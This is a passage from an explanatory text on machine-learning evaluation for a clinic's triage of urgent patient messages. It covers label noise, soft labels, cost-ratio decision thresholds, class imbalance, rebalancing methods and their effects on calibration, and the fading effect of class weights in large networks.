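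Errors in a test set matter even more when the class of interest is rare. Suppose 200 of the clinic's 10,000 messages are urgent, and staff mislabel 1% of the urgent messages and 1% of the routine ones. They mark 198 urgent messages and 98 routine ones as urgent, 296 in total. A perfect model flags only the 200 urgent messages, so it catches 198 of the 296 marked urgent. Its measured sensitivity is 67%, although its true sensitivity is 100%. A model that copied the staff's marks exactly would score 100% but be worse for patients, because it would miss two urgent messages and flag 98 routine ones.

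The clinic would therefore gain more from labelling its test set carefully than from spreading the same effort over the whole archive. If it has time to reread only some messages, it should include a random sample as well as those its model flags as suspicious. If it rereads only the flagged messages, it could miss errors the model makes on the others.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

The clinic can record how readers' opinions were divided on each message instead of choosing one label. If two of five readers mark a message urgent, its soft label is 0.4. Log loss can use this number in place of 0 or 1. Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Image classifiers trained on the spread of opinions did better on new kinds of images than classifiers trained on a single label per image.

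With log loss, training on a soft label of 0.4 has the same effect as training on five copies of the message, two marked urgent and three marked routine. If the clinic assigned each archived message to one random reader, a flexible model with plentiful data would learn the same probability from those single marks. With soft labels, the model needs fewer messages because each label contains less random variation. Soft labels also preserve the difference between a message that splits the staff and one on which they agree, which majority vote discards. But 0.4 is the share of readers who would mark the message urgent, and this can be far from the probability that the patient needs urgent care.

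Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest asking experts to rate their confidence in each label from 0 to 1. This could distinguish a confident minority from a group in which everyone is unsure, if people judge their own confidence reasonably well.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps track of who gave each label and trains a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new case. The developer then decides what kinds of people should sit on a "jury", and the system combines their predicted verdicts. The researchers applied it to toxic online comments, where people's judgements vary with their experience and background. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

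The clinic could use the same method to give cardiology nurses more seats on the jury for messages about chest pain. It would need enough labels from each nurse to predict their judgement, and someone would have to defend the choice of jury. Whether a comment is toxic depends largely on how its readers react, so someone has to choose whose reactions count. The same choice arises when people compare two answers from a language model. But a stroke is urgent regardless of the jury's opinion, and for messages about possible strokes the clinic learns more by finding out what happened to the patient than by predicting another opinion.

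## Turning the cost of each error into a decision rule

The clinic judges one missed case to be as bad as 20 false alarms, so its cost ratio, $r$, is 20. It can use this ratio to calculate which messages to flag.

### Comparing the cost of flagging and not flagging

Take a message with probability $p$ of being urgent, and count costs in units of one false alarm. If the clinic flags the message, it raises a false alarm with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $1-p$. If the clinic leaves the message in the queue, it misses an urgent case with probability $p$, so the expected cost is $rp$. Flagging is cheaper when

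$$rp > 1-p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+r} = c$$

With $r = 20$, the decision threshold $c$ is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A message with a 4% chance of being urgent has an expected cost of 0.80 if the clinic leaves it in the queue and 0.96 if the clinic flags it, so the clinic should leave it. At 6% the costs are 1.20 and 0.94, so the clinic should flag it, even though 94 out of 100 such messages are routine.

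The clinic can use the same units to calculate a total cost for each of the earlier models. Model A misses all 200 urgent messages, and Model B misses 40 and raises 600 false alarms. The clinic could also flag every message, which would catch all 200 urgent ones but raise 9,800 false alarms.

| Cost ratio $r$ | Threshold $c$ | Cost of Model A | Cost of Model B | Cost of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
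| 1 | 50% | 200 | 640 | 9,800 |
| 3.75 | 21% | 750 | 750 | 9,800 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4,000 | 1,400 | 9,800 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 20,000 | 4,600 | 9,800 |
| 230 | 0.4% | 46,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Model B beats Model A if a missed case is more than 3.75 times as bad as a false alarm, and it beats flagging everything if that ratio, $r$, is below 230. Staff who disagree about whether $r$ is 10 or 50 would therefore still choose Model B from the three options. They would disagree about which messages to flag, because the threshold is 9.1% when $r$ is 10 and 2.0% when $r$ is 50.

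### From medical treatment to machine learning

The rule is older than machine learning. Flores and colleagues take their version from a 1922 cost model by Anders Ångström, who studied weather warnings. In medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975 as a rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat:

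$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

$B$ is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and $H$ is how much it harms a patient who doesn't. The ratio $B/H$ corresponds to the clinic's $r$. Because $B$ is the difference that treatment makes, it can be small even for a terrible disease. Similarly, the clinic's $r$ should reflect how much harm a prompt reply prevents rather than how ill the patient is.

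Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

The clinic's equivalent of a test might be a quick skim by an assistant. Suppose a skim costs a quarter as much as a false alarm and always reveals whether the message is urgent. Skimming costs less on average than leaving the message unflagged when $20p > 0.25$, which means $p$ is above 1.25%. It costs less on average than flagging the message when $1-p > 0.25$, which means $p$ is below 75%. The clinic should have an assistant skim messages with $p$ between these thresholds. A real skim would sometimes give the wrong answer, which would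 narrow this range.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule for machine learning. Cost-sensitive learning means training or using a model so as to lower the total cost of its errors instead of their number. Elkan also allows correct decisions to have costs, such as the time staff spend on an urgent message that the model caught. The ratio then becomes

$$r = \frac{\text{cost of missing an urgent message} - \text{cost of catching it}}{\text{cost of flagging a routine message} - \text{cost of leaving it}}$$

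Doubling every cost, or adding the same amount to every cost, leaves $r$ and the decisions unchanged.

Elkan warns against measuring these costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. But the bank has the same money after refusing either kind of applicant, so both refusals should have the same cost. With corrected costs, the bank would still refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default, but the totals would change. In Elkan's example, the bank's finances differ by 8 between two groups of four customers, while the faulty costs differ by only 6. The clinic's total of 1,400 has the same limitation, because it leaves out the work of handling the 160 urgent messages that Model B catches. The clinic can use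 the total to compare models on the same queue, but not to compare a quiet month with a busy one.

### Three ways to apply the cost ratio

The clinic can train with ordinary log loss and flag every message that scores above 4.8%. It can instead count each urgent message 20 times in the loss and flag every message that scores above 50%. Or it can require a minimum sensitivity, such as 95%, and choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms.

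The first two methods agree if the model is flexible and has plenty of data. Let $\eta$ again be the probability of an urgent label. With a weight of $r$ on urgent messages, the output that minimises the loss is

$$q = \frac{r\eta}{r\eta + 1 - \eta}$$

This is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is above $1/(1+r)$, so both methods flag the same messages.

They can disagree when the model is too simple to fit every kind of message. Suppose the clinic's 10,000 messages are of three kinds.

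| Kind of message | Messages | Urgent | Share urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an emergency symptom | 200 | 107 | 53.5% |
| Mentions only a milder new symptom | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Mentions no new symptom | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |

A very simple model can split the messages only once, separating either emergency symptoms or any new symptom from everything else. The first split has the lower total log loss (664 against 715), so ordinary training chooses it. The milder symptoms then share a group with the 9,000 other messages. That group's average probability is about 0.9%, below the 4.8% threshold, so the clinic flags only the 200 messages about emergency symptoms, at a total cost of 1,953.

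If each urgent message counts 20 times, the second split has the lower loss (5,061 against 5,488). The clinic then flags all 1,000 messages that mention a new symptom, and the cost falls to 1,745. A model that could separate all three kinds would flag the same 1,000 messages under either method. Weighting helped here because it made the simple model fit the distinction that matters near the threshold.

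Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. He argues that changing the balance of the classes, which has much the same effect as weighting them, makes little difference to standard decision-tree and Bayesian methods. If the clinic changes its mind about $r$, it can also move the threshold immediately, whereas new weights require retraining. Weighted scores also aren't probabilities. For example, a message with a 10% chance of being urgent gets a score of 0.69.

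A clinic that uses both methods counts the harm of a missed case twice. If it weights urgent messages by 20 and also flags every score above 4.8%, it flags every message with more than a 0.25% chance of being urgent, as though one missed case were as bad as 400 false alarms.

Setting a minimum sensitivity also leads to a threshold on the probability. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules that catch a given share of one class, the rule with the fewest false alarms applies a cut-off to how strongly the evidence favours that class. Every minimum sensitivity therefore corresponds to some cost ratio. If the clinic needed a threshold of 1% to catch 95% of urgent messages, it would be acting as if $r$ were 99.

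This ratio changes with the circumstances. Suppose urgent messages became half as common but otherwise looked the same. To keep catching 95% of them, the clinic would have to accept about as many false alarms as before while helping half as many patients. With a fixed $r$ and updated probabilities, it would stop flagging some of the weaker cases. If the clinic later switches to a worse model, a minimum sensitivity protects patients because the extra errors fall on staff as false alarms, whereas with a fixed $r$ some of those errors would be missed cases.

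### The rule needs the probability of the true outcome

The derivation assumes that $p$ is the real probability that the message is urgent. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model doesn't have to be calibrated everywhere, as long as it puts each message on the correct side of the threshold. If messages that score 20% are urgent 40% of the time, the clinic makes the same decision about them, because both figures are above the threshold. Mistaking 3% for 6%, or the reverse, would change the decision, because the threshold lies between them.

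If the scores are badly calibrated but in the right order, the clinic can calculate the total cost of errors at every possible threshold on labelled messages and choose the one with the lowest total. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-Sensitive* reports that a threshold chosen this way on training data almost always led to lower costs than the theoretical one. According to Flores and colleagues, finding the best threshold for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

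Neither calibration nor trial and error removes label noise if the clinic checks against the same staff labels. If staff mark 40% of urgent messages routine, the noise formula gives a learned probability of $0.6p$. A cut-off of 4.8% on this number flags a message only when

$$p > \frac{1}{21 \times 0.6} \approx 7.9\%$$

The clinic would think it was counting a missed case as 20 false alarms, but it would act as if the ratio were 11.6.

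Symmetric noise does more damage here than one-sided noise, although it is harmless at a 50% cut-off. If staff mislabel 10% of urgent messages and 10% of routine ones, the learned probability is $0.8p + 0.1$. This is never below 10%, so every message exceeds the 4.8% cut-off and the clinic flags the whole queue, at a cost of 9,800.

If the clinic knows the error rates, it can apply the same formula to the threshold. The right cut-off for the learned probability is then 2.9% in the one-sided case and 13.8% in the symmetric case. No single cut-off works if the error rates vary between kinds of message. The heartburn messages happen to be safe without this correction, because their learned probability of 10% is still above the original threshold. But if another kind of message were urgent 10% of the time and staff again recognised only a third of the urgent ones, the model would learn a probability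 of 3.3% and the clinic would wrongly leave those messages in the queue.

A minimum sensitivity is less vulnerable to labelling errors when staff miss urgent messages at random. If they miss 40% of urgent messages this way and never mark a routine one urgent, the messages they mark are a random sample of all urgent messages, so the clinic can measure sensitivity correctly on them. But if the urgent messages they miss are mostly about heartburn, the sample contains too few of those, and the measured sensitivity mostly reflects the emergencies that staff already recognise.

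### Where the cost ratio comes from

No training data contain $r$, so someone has to choose it. The clinic could start from the error rates that a profession officially accepts. In the United States, ambulance crews decide which injured people need a specialised trauma centre. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives targets of at most 5% for under-triage, the share of seriously injured patients who go to a hospital that isn't a trauma centre, and at most 35% for over-triage, the share of patients with lesser injuries who go to a trauma centre unnecessarily. The higher limit for over-triage reflects the judgement that it wastes resources, while under-triage is associated with more deaths.

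The clinic can't simply copy these limits. A model that just met both would miss 10 of the clinic's 200 urgent messages and raise 3,430 false alarms. At $r = 20$, these errors would be as bad as 3,630 false alarms, compared with 1,400 for Model B. The clinic should prefer this model to Model B only if one missed case is as bad as at least 94 false alarms. If 20% of messages were urgent and both models kept the same error rates, that threshold would fall to about 8. A pair of error limits therefore doesn't determine $r$ unless the prevalence is also known.

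The stated limits have also varied. In *Trauma System Overtriage*, Cohen, Fullerton and colleagues (2014) cite an American College of Surgeons recommendation to keep over-triage below 50%, and they measured over-triage at their own trauma centre using six definitions. The College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to review their rates of over- and under-triage. The College released a new edition in October 2026, effective October 2027.

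Actual practice can be far from a stated tolerance. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found 14% to 34% under-triage and 12% to 31% over-triage, so the systems it covered met the target for false alarms but not the one for missed cases. In *Severely Injured Trauma Patients Are Undertriaged at Nontrauma Centers* (2025), Jacoby Bryce and colleagues report that 58% of severely injured adults who first went to lower-level trauma centres or other hospitals in 2019 were never transferred to a higher-level centre. This doesn't show that doctors consider such misses acceptable, since distance or a shortage of beds can also prevent a transfer.

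The clinic faces the same difficulty if it infers $r$ from its staff's past decisions. If nurses usually stop opening messages once the chance of urgency falls below 10%, they act as if $r$ were 9, but they may just have run out of time. *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds* (1992) applied similar reasoning to doctors diagnosing heart disease from exercise tests, and concluded that factors other than the probability of disease may affect their decisions. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors act at thresholds above or below the one the formula gives, and that models based on regret sometimes describe their choices better.

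Elicitation means asking people directly. The clinic could ask whether staff should open a given number of routine messages to avoid missing one urgent message, and raise the number until people are undecided. It should ask both patients, who suffer most from missed cases, and staff, who do most of the extra work.

Laws and ethical rules can limit the choice. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken as a ratio, this means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, so a conviction requires a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or about 91%. Other rules exclude certain considerations or override the calculation. The surgeons' standards require trauma centres to base transfers solely on the patient's needs, regardless of insurance. They also list eight criteria, including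 a gunshot wound to the chest, that trigger the highest level of trauma response without any estimate of probability. The clinic could likewise flag every message that mentions sudden weakness on one side of the body.

### Costs that differ and harms that resist comparison

People who face the same risks can want different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate this with rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. In a trial of patients with a previous clot, 7.1% of those on a placebo had another, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, so the drug prevented about 81% of clots. It also added a 4.8% risk of bleeding. A patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should take the drug if their own risk of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%.

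Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%, and others would accept no extra bleeds. Whether a patient with a 3% risk should take the drug therefore depends on their values, even if everyone agrees on the medical facts.

A doctor can discuss this with each patient, but a clinic with a shared queue usually can't. The clinic can at least keep the probability separate from the cost, so that anyone can apply a different ratio to the same model. It can also use a range of ratios. If reasonable people's ratios run from 10 to 50, they agree about every message with a probability below 2.0% or above 9.1%, and the clinic can focus its discussion on the messages in between.

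The cost of an error also differs between cases. Elkan's example is a bank that must pay for any fraudulent card transaction it approves. He values a correct refusal at \$20, a wrongful refusal at minus \$20, and an approved legitimate purchase at 2% of its price. With these values, the bank should refuse a \$100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a \$1,000 purchase if it is above 3.8%. For the clinic, a missed stroke might be as bad as 100 false alarms and a missed toenail infection as bad as 5. The thresholds would then be 1.0% and 16.7%, but the clinic could use them only if its model predicted each kind of emergency separately.

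A deeper objection is that some harms have no common scale. Many people refuse to express a death as a multiple of an hour of a nurse's time. But the clinic still has to make the trade-off, because any threshold it picks corresponds to a ratio between the two. If it treated a missed case as infinitely bad, the threshold would be zero and it would have to flag all 10,000 messages.

The objection still has some force, because the ratio behind a threshold describes what the clinic does, and the staff may not believe it is the true value of a patient's safety. People who can't agree on a ratio may find it easier to agree on a minimum sensitivity or a list of symptoms that staff must always check. They should then work out the ratio their choice implies, in case nobody would defend it.

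### Tired staff and full queues

The total of 1,400 assumes that staff recognise every urgent message the model flags and that each false alarm adds the same amount. Staff who open hundreds of routine messages may start to skim flagged messages or ignore the flags. This is alarm fatigue, and it means false alarms can cause staff to miss urgent messages.

Suppose the clinic lowers Model B's threshold, which catches 20 more urgent messages and adds 300 false alarms. By the simple calculation, the cost falls from 1,400 to 1,300. But the list of flagged messages has grown from 760 to 1,080, and hurried staff might now overlook one in 20 of the 180 urgent messages on it. These nine misses add 180 to the cost, bringing it to 1,480, which is higher than the original 1,400. The clinic can keep the rule if it counts the urgent messages that staff miss as well as those that the model misses. This requires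 measuring how staff respond to longer lists, which the model's test results don't show.

The rule also applies to each message separately, as if staff could always open one more. Flores and colleagues distinguish such independent decisions from those with a fixed quota, like allocating intensive-care beds, where giving a bed to one patient takes it from another. If 760 messages are above the clinic's threshold but staff have time for only 500, they should open the 500 with the highest probabilities. If every missed case is equally bad, $r$ doesn't affect this order.

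The clinic can still use the cost ratio to estimate the harm from the staff shortage. Suppose the first message that staff have no time for has a 9% chance of being urgent. The clinic is then acting as if $r$ were about 10, although nobody has changed their mind about the harm of a missed case. Leaving this message has an expected cost of 1.80, and opening it has an expected cost of 0.91. Time for one more message would therefore reduce the expected cost by 0.89 units, which a manager can compare with the cost of another nurse.

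If some missed cases are worse than others, staff with limited time should open messages in order of expected harm instead of probability. Suppose missing a stroke causes 100 units of harm and missing an infected toenail causes 5. A message with a 5% chance of a stroke then has an expected harm of 5, and a message with a 30% chance of an infected toenail has an expected harm of 1.5. Staff should open the message about the possible stroke first, although it is much less likely to be urgent.

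## Rare classes, and what rebalancing does to a model

Only 2% of the clinic's messages are urgent. Many developers see such an imbalance as a defect in the data and correct it before training, for example by copying the urgent messages until both classes are the same size. This changes the probabilities that the model learns, and a clinic that doesn't allow for the change can end up giving missed urgent messages a weight, relative to false alarms, that nobody chose.

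### Imbalance alone does not distort probabilities

With ample data, a flexible model trained to minimise log loss learns to output the probability of an urgent label, whether that probability is 50% or 0.5%.

For *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues trained logistic regressions on simulated data sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, of whom 30%, 10% or 1% had the event of interest. They ran each of 24 scenarios 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new simulated patients. Their main measure, the calibration intercept, is how far the predictions have to move, in log odds, to match the observed frequencies. (The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$.) The ideal value is zero, and a negative value means the predictions are too high. Without correction for imbalance, the median intercept stayed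 between −0.05 and 0.03, even when only 1% of patients had the event.

### How a rare class can still suffer

The most common problem is a default cut-off of 50%. In the simulations with a 1% event rate, the uncorrected models had a median sensitivity of 0% at this cut-off, although their probabilities were accurate. The researchers also used data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours to predict which tumours were malignant, as 20% were. With a 50% cut-off, a standard logistic regression detected 31% of the cancers. Lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, raised that share to around 70% without retraining the model.

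A rare class may also have too few examples. Suppose dizziness has nothing to do with urgency and appears in 10% of all messages. In an archive of 200 urgent and 9,800 routine messages, it could easily appear by chance in 6% to 14% of the urgent messages, but only in 9.4% to 10.6% of the routine ones. A model might therefore learn to treat dizziness as a sign of urgency. Collecting more routine messages would barely help, and copying the urgent ones adds no information.

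Limited capacity is another cause, as in the earlier example of a model that could split the messages only once. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and the average loss is often lower when they are on the rare class.

Finally, gradient descent can learn rare classes slowly. This basic training method changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the average loss, so a class that makes up 2% of the data has little influence on each step. To show the effect, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use a toy problem in which each class has its own parameter $w_k$, whose best value is zero. If $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in class $k$ and $\alpha$ is the step size, then after $t$ steps

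$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

With a step size of 1, the parameter for a class with 98% of the data covers 98% of the distance in one step. The parameter for the other 2% needs 34 steps to cover half the distance and 228 steps to cover 99%. Much larger steps would make the first parameter overshoot.

Kunstner and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They built a set of handwritten digits in which half the images belonged to 10 classes of about 5,000 images each, and the other half to about 10,000 classes of five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the second half. Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each parameter, made progress on both. The two methods differed in the same way on rare words when they trained a small language model. Gradient descent can still learn imbalanced classes quickly if the examples have almost nothing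 in common. The experiments mostly measured loss on the training data, so they don't show how well the models would do on new cases.

The clinic could easily overlook such a delay. Suppose its model starts by giving every message a 50% probability of being urgent, then learns only that most messages are routine and lowers the probability to 2% for all of them. The average log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, which looks like progress, but the loss on urgent messages rises from 0.69 to 3.91. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes how performance on the rare class deteriorates early in training, and *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) develops a theory of why gradient descent fits the majority first. The clinic could track the loss on urgent messages separately to see whether to train for longer.

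### Five ways to rebalance

Suppose the clinic trains its model on an archive with the same mix of the two classes as its queue. It can give the classes equal influence in several ways.

| Method | What the clinic does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | Keeps 200 routine messages and discards 9,600 | Wastes most of the data |
| Random oversampling | Copies urgent messages until it has 9,800 | The model may memorise the copies |
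| Synthetic examples | Creates 9,600 artificial urgent messages | Some may be unrealistic |
| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on each urgent message by 49 | The effect can fade in large networks |
| Logit adjustment | Shifts the model's log odds by 3.89 | The shift adds no information about urgent messages |

The usual method for making synthetic examples is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique. It takes an example from the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbours in that class, and creates a new example at a random point on the line between them. It might combine a 40-year-old patient with a temperature of 38°C and a 60-year-old with 39°C into a 50-year-old with 38.5°C. That patient is plausible, but applying the same method to a yes-or-no feature such as pregnancy can produce a value between yes and no, which no real patient could have.

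Logit adjustment shifts a model's logit, the log odds of its output. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is urgent are the overall odds of urgency, here 1 to 49, multiplied by how much more common such a message is among urgent messages than among routine ones. Subtracting the logarithm of the overall odds, −3.89, leaves only the logarithm of the second factor, so a message with a probability of 2% gets an adjusted score of 50%. *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) applies the shift either to a trained model or inside the loss during training. *BeeTLe* (2023), a model that predicts which parts of a protein antibodies recognise, uses a two-class version of the loss.

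With two classes, adjusting a trained model and using a 50% threshold gives exactly the same decisions as using a 2% threshold on the unadjusted model. Adjusting the loss can produce a different model, because it pushes training toward a wider margin around rare examples. *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces* (2021) states that such margin methods generally do better than weighting on problems with many rare classes. However, *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) notes that common classes still contribute more to each training step under a closely related loss, so the model can still learn rare classes slowly.

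The size of the shift also matters. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) argues that with finite data the best adjustment differs from the raw class frequencies, and it estimates the adjustment from models' predictions instead. Applying two corrections at once can overcorrect. On a set of photographs with 100 classes of unequal size, *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment lowered accuracy on the common classes from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0%.

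Logit adjustment aims for a low balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in each class. Balanced error is 50% for Model A, which misses every urgent message, and 13% for Model B, so it ranks them sensibly. But it gives the 200 urgent messages together the same weight as the 9,800 routine ones, so one missed urgent message counts as much as 49 false alarms.

### The cost ratio hidden in a rebalanced score

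The clinic can convert a rebalanced score back into a probability. Let $s$ be the score, $\pi'$ the share of urgent messages in the rebalanced data, and $\pi$ their true prevalence. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

For equal classes and a true prevalence of 2%, this means dividing the odds by 49. The next table gives the true probability for several scores, and the cost ratio $r$ the clinic would be using if it flagged every message above each score.

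| Rebalanced score | True probability | Cost ratio if the clinic cuts there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 441 |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 49 |
| 0.71 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 0.90 | 15.5% | 5.4 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 1 |

A developer who balances the classes and keeps the default cut-off of 0.50 therefore sets $r$ to 49. The clinic chose 20, which requires a cut-off of about 0.71. A message with a 3% chance of being urgent gets a rebalanced score of 0.60, so the default cut-off would flag it. By the clinic's values, flagging the message has an expected loss of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for leaving it.

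The hidden ratio depends only on how rare the class is. At a prevalence of 4% it would be 24, and at 1% it would be 99. If urgent messages became twice as common and the developer rebalanced the new data, each missed case would carry about half as much weight in training, even though the harm had not changed. To use the 0.50 cut-off with $r = 20$, the clinic could keep one in 20 routine messages, which gives 490 routine messages to 200 urgent ones.

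The same formula can adapt a model to a service with a different prevalence. Flores and colleagues point out that this requires label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the examples within each class look the same. If another service had a prevalence of 8%, four times the clinic's, a message that the clinic's model scores at 4.8% would have a 17.6% probability of being urgent. The formula would fail if the extra urgent messages came from an epidemic with unfamiliar symptoms. Random undersampling and oversampling change only the mix of classes, so the formula suits them well. SMOTE also changes what the urgent examples look like, so the formula may not fully correct its scores.

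### What happens to calibration in practice

The simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues agree well with this arithmetic. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the median calibration intercept was −4.5 or lower when 1% of patients had the event, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The formula gives about −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8, so the change in prevalence seems to explain most of the error. Adjusting the intercept on the original training data almost always fixed this error. But SMOTE and, to a lesser degree, oversampling also made predictions too extreme, which adjusting the intercept can't correct.

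Rebalancing did not make the models better at ranking patients. A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the simulations, rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. In the ovarian cancer data, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. Rebalancing improved sensitivity, but moving the threshold on the original model improved it just as much.

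This study covered only logistic regression. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on SMOTE, simulations from 2025 extended the result to other machine-learning algorithms. In every scenario, models without a correction were calibrated at least as well as corrected models, and recalibration didn't always fix the corrected ones. The review also describes a 2024 study of 1,566 models on four health databases, in which random resampling generally didn't improve the AUC and led to overestimated risks.

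*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test on real clinical tasks among the recent studies. It retrained models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. On average, resampling lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, by 0.029 to 0.080. For example, a model for undiagnosed diabetes had an AUC of 0.83 before and after undersampling, but its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.184.

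The one exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. The dataset had about 3.7 million measurements, of which 1.85% were low, so discarding most of the others still left plenty of data. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Two of the models trained on the original data were also poorly calibrated, with intercepts of about −3. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes, and they acknowledge that milder ratios might do less damage.

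Liu (2026) takes a more favourable view of SMOTE in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, which tests random forests and gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, on five public datasets. SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by only 0.009, and Liu judges that better ranking typically outweighed this increase. Undersampling did far more harm. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because so little training data remained. Recalibrating the models afterwards removed most of the damage with almost no loss of AUC.

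Liu's five datasets are too few to overturn the larger study's finding that SMOTE slightly lowered the AUC on average. Both studies recommend checking calibration after resampling and recalibrating if necessary. Much of the earlier research couldn't have detected the problem, because none of the 71 empirical studies that *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined reported a measure of calibration. Some developers now avoid correcting for class imbalance because the correction can harm calibration. For example, *IHIT-BED*, a model that looks for signs of bacteria in the blood of emergency patients, was trained without one, although only 6.6% of its training cases were positive.

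Moving the threshold is a simpler way for the clinic to catch more urgent messages than rebalancing. Rebalancing would make sense if it improved the ranking of messages the model hadn't trained on, or if the model was too simple or slow to learn the urgent class. If the clinic rebalances, it should then recalibrate the scores on a set of messages with the true proportion of urgent ones before applying its 4.8% threshold.

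### Why weights can lose their effect

Class weights help determine which errors a simple model makes. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade errors on one class for errors on another. Training on log loss still makes the network more confident and its margins larger, and the effect of the class weights gradually fades.

To see why, take the urgent message and the routine message that are closest to the boundary between the classes, and let their margins be $u$ and $v$. When margins are large, log loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. If urgent messages have a weight of 49, the best position for the boundary satisfies

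$$49e^{-u} = e^{-v}, \quad\text{so}\quad u - v = \ln 49 \approx 3.89$$

When the two margins add up to 10, the boundary is 69% of the way from the urgent message to the routine one. When they add up to 100, it is 52% of the way, which is almost where it would be without weights.

Large networks are more complicated than this, so Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested the idea in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, using weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images that a network classified as dogs had no clear relation to its weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% agreement between models with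 the same weights but different random starting points.

The same happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, but with the more extreme weights it took over 100 passes through the training data. Developers usually train that model for three or four passes, so the weights would still matter in ordinary use. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) also preserved some of the weights' effect, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. But the result then depended on both the strength of the penalty and the weights, so it is hard to convert a cost ratio into a weight.

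*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a mathematical account of the fading effect, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached broadly the same conclusion. By contrast, when Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weights didn't undo the change. If the clinic uses a large network, it can't assume that a weight of 20 will produce a cost ratio of 20, so it would have to measure the resulting errors, or calibrate the probabilities and apply a threshold.

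### Rare subgroups inside a class

Equal class sizes also don't help a rare kind of case within a class. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 200 urgent messages describe strokes. Model B could catch 155 of the other 180 and only five of the strokes. Its sensitivity would still be 80% overall, but only 25% for strokes. If the clinic copied every urgent message 49 times, strokes would still make up a tenth of the urgent class.

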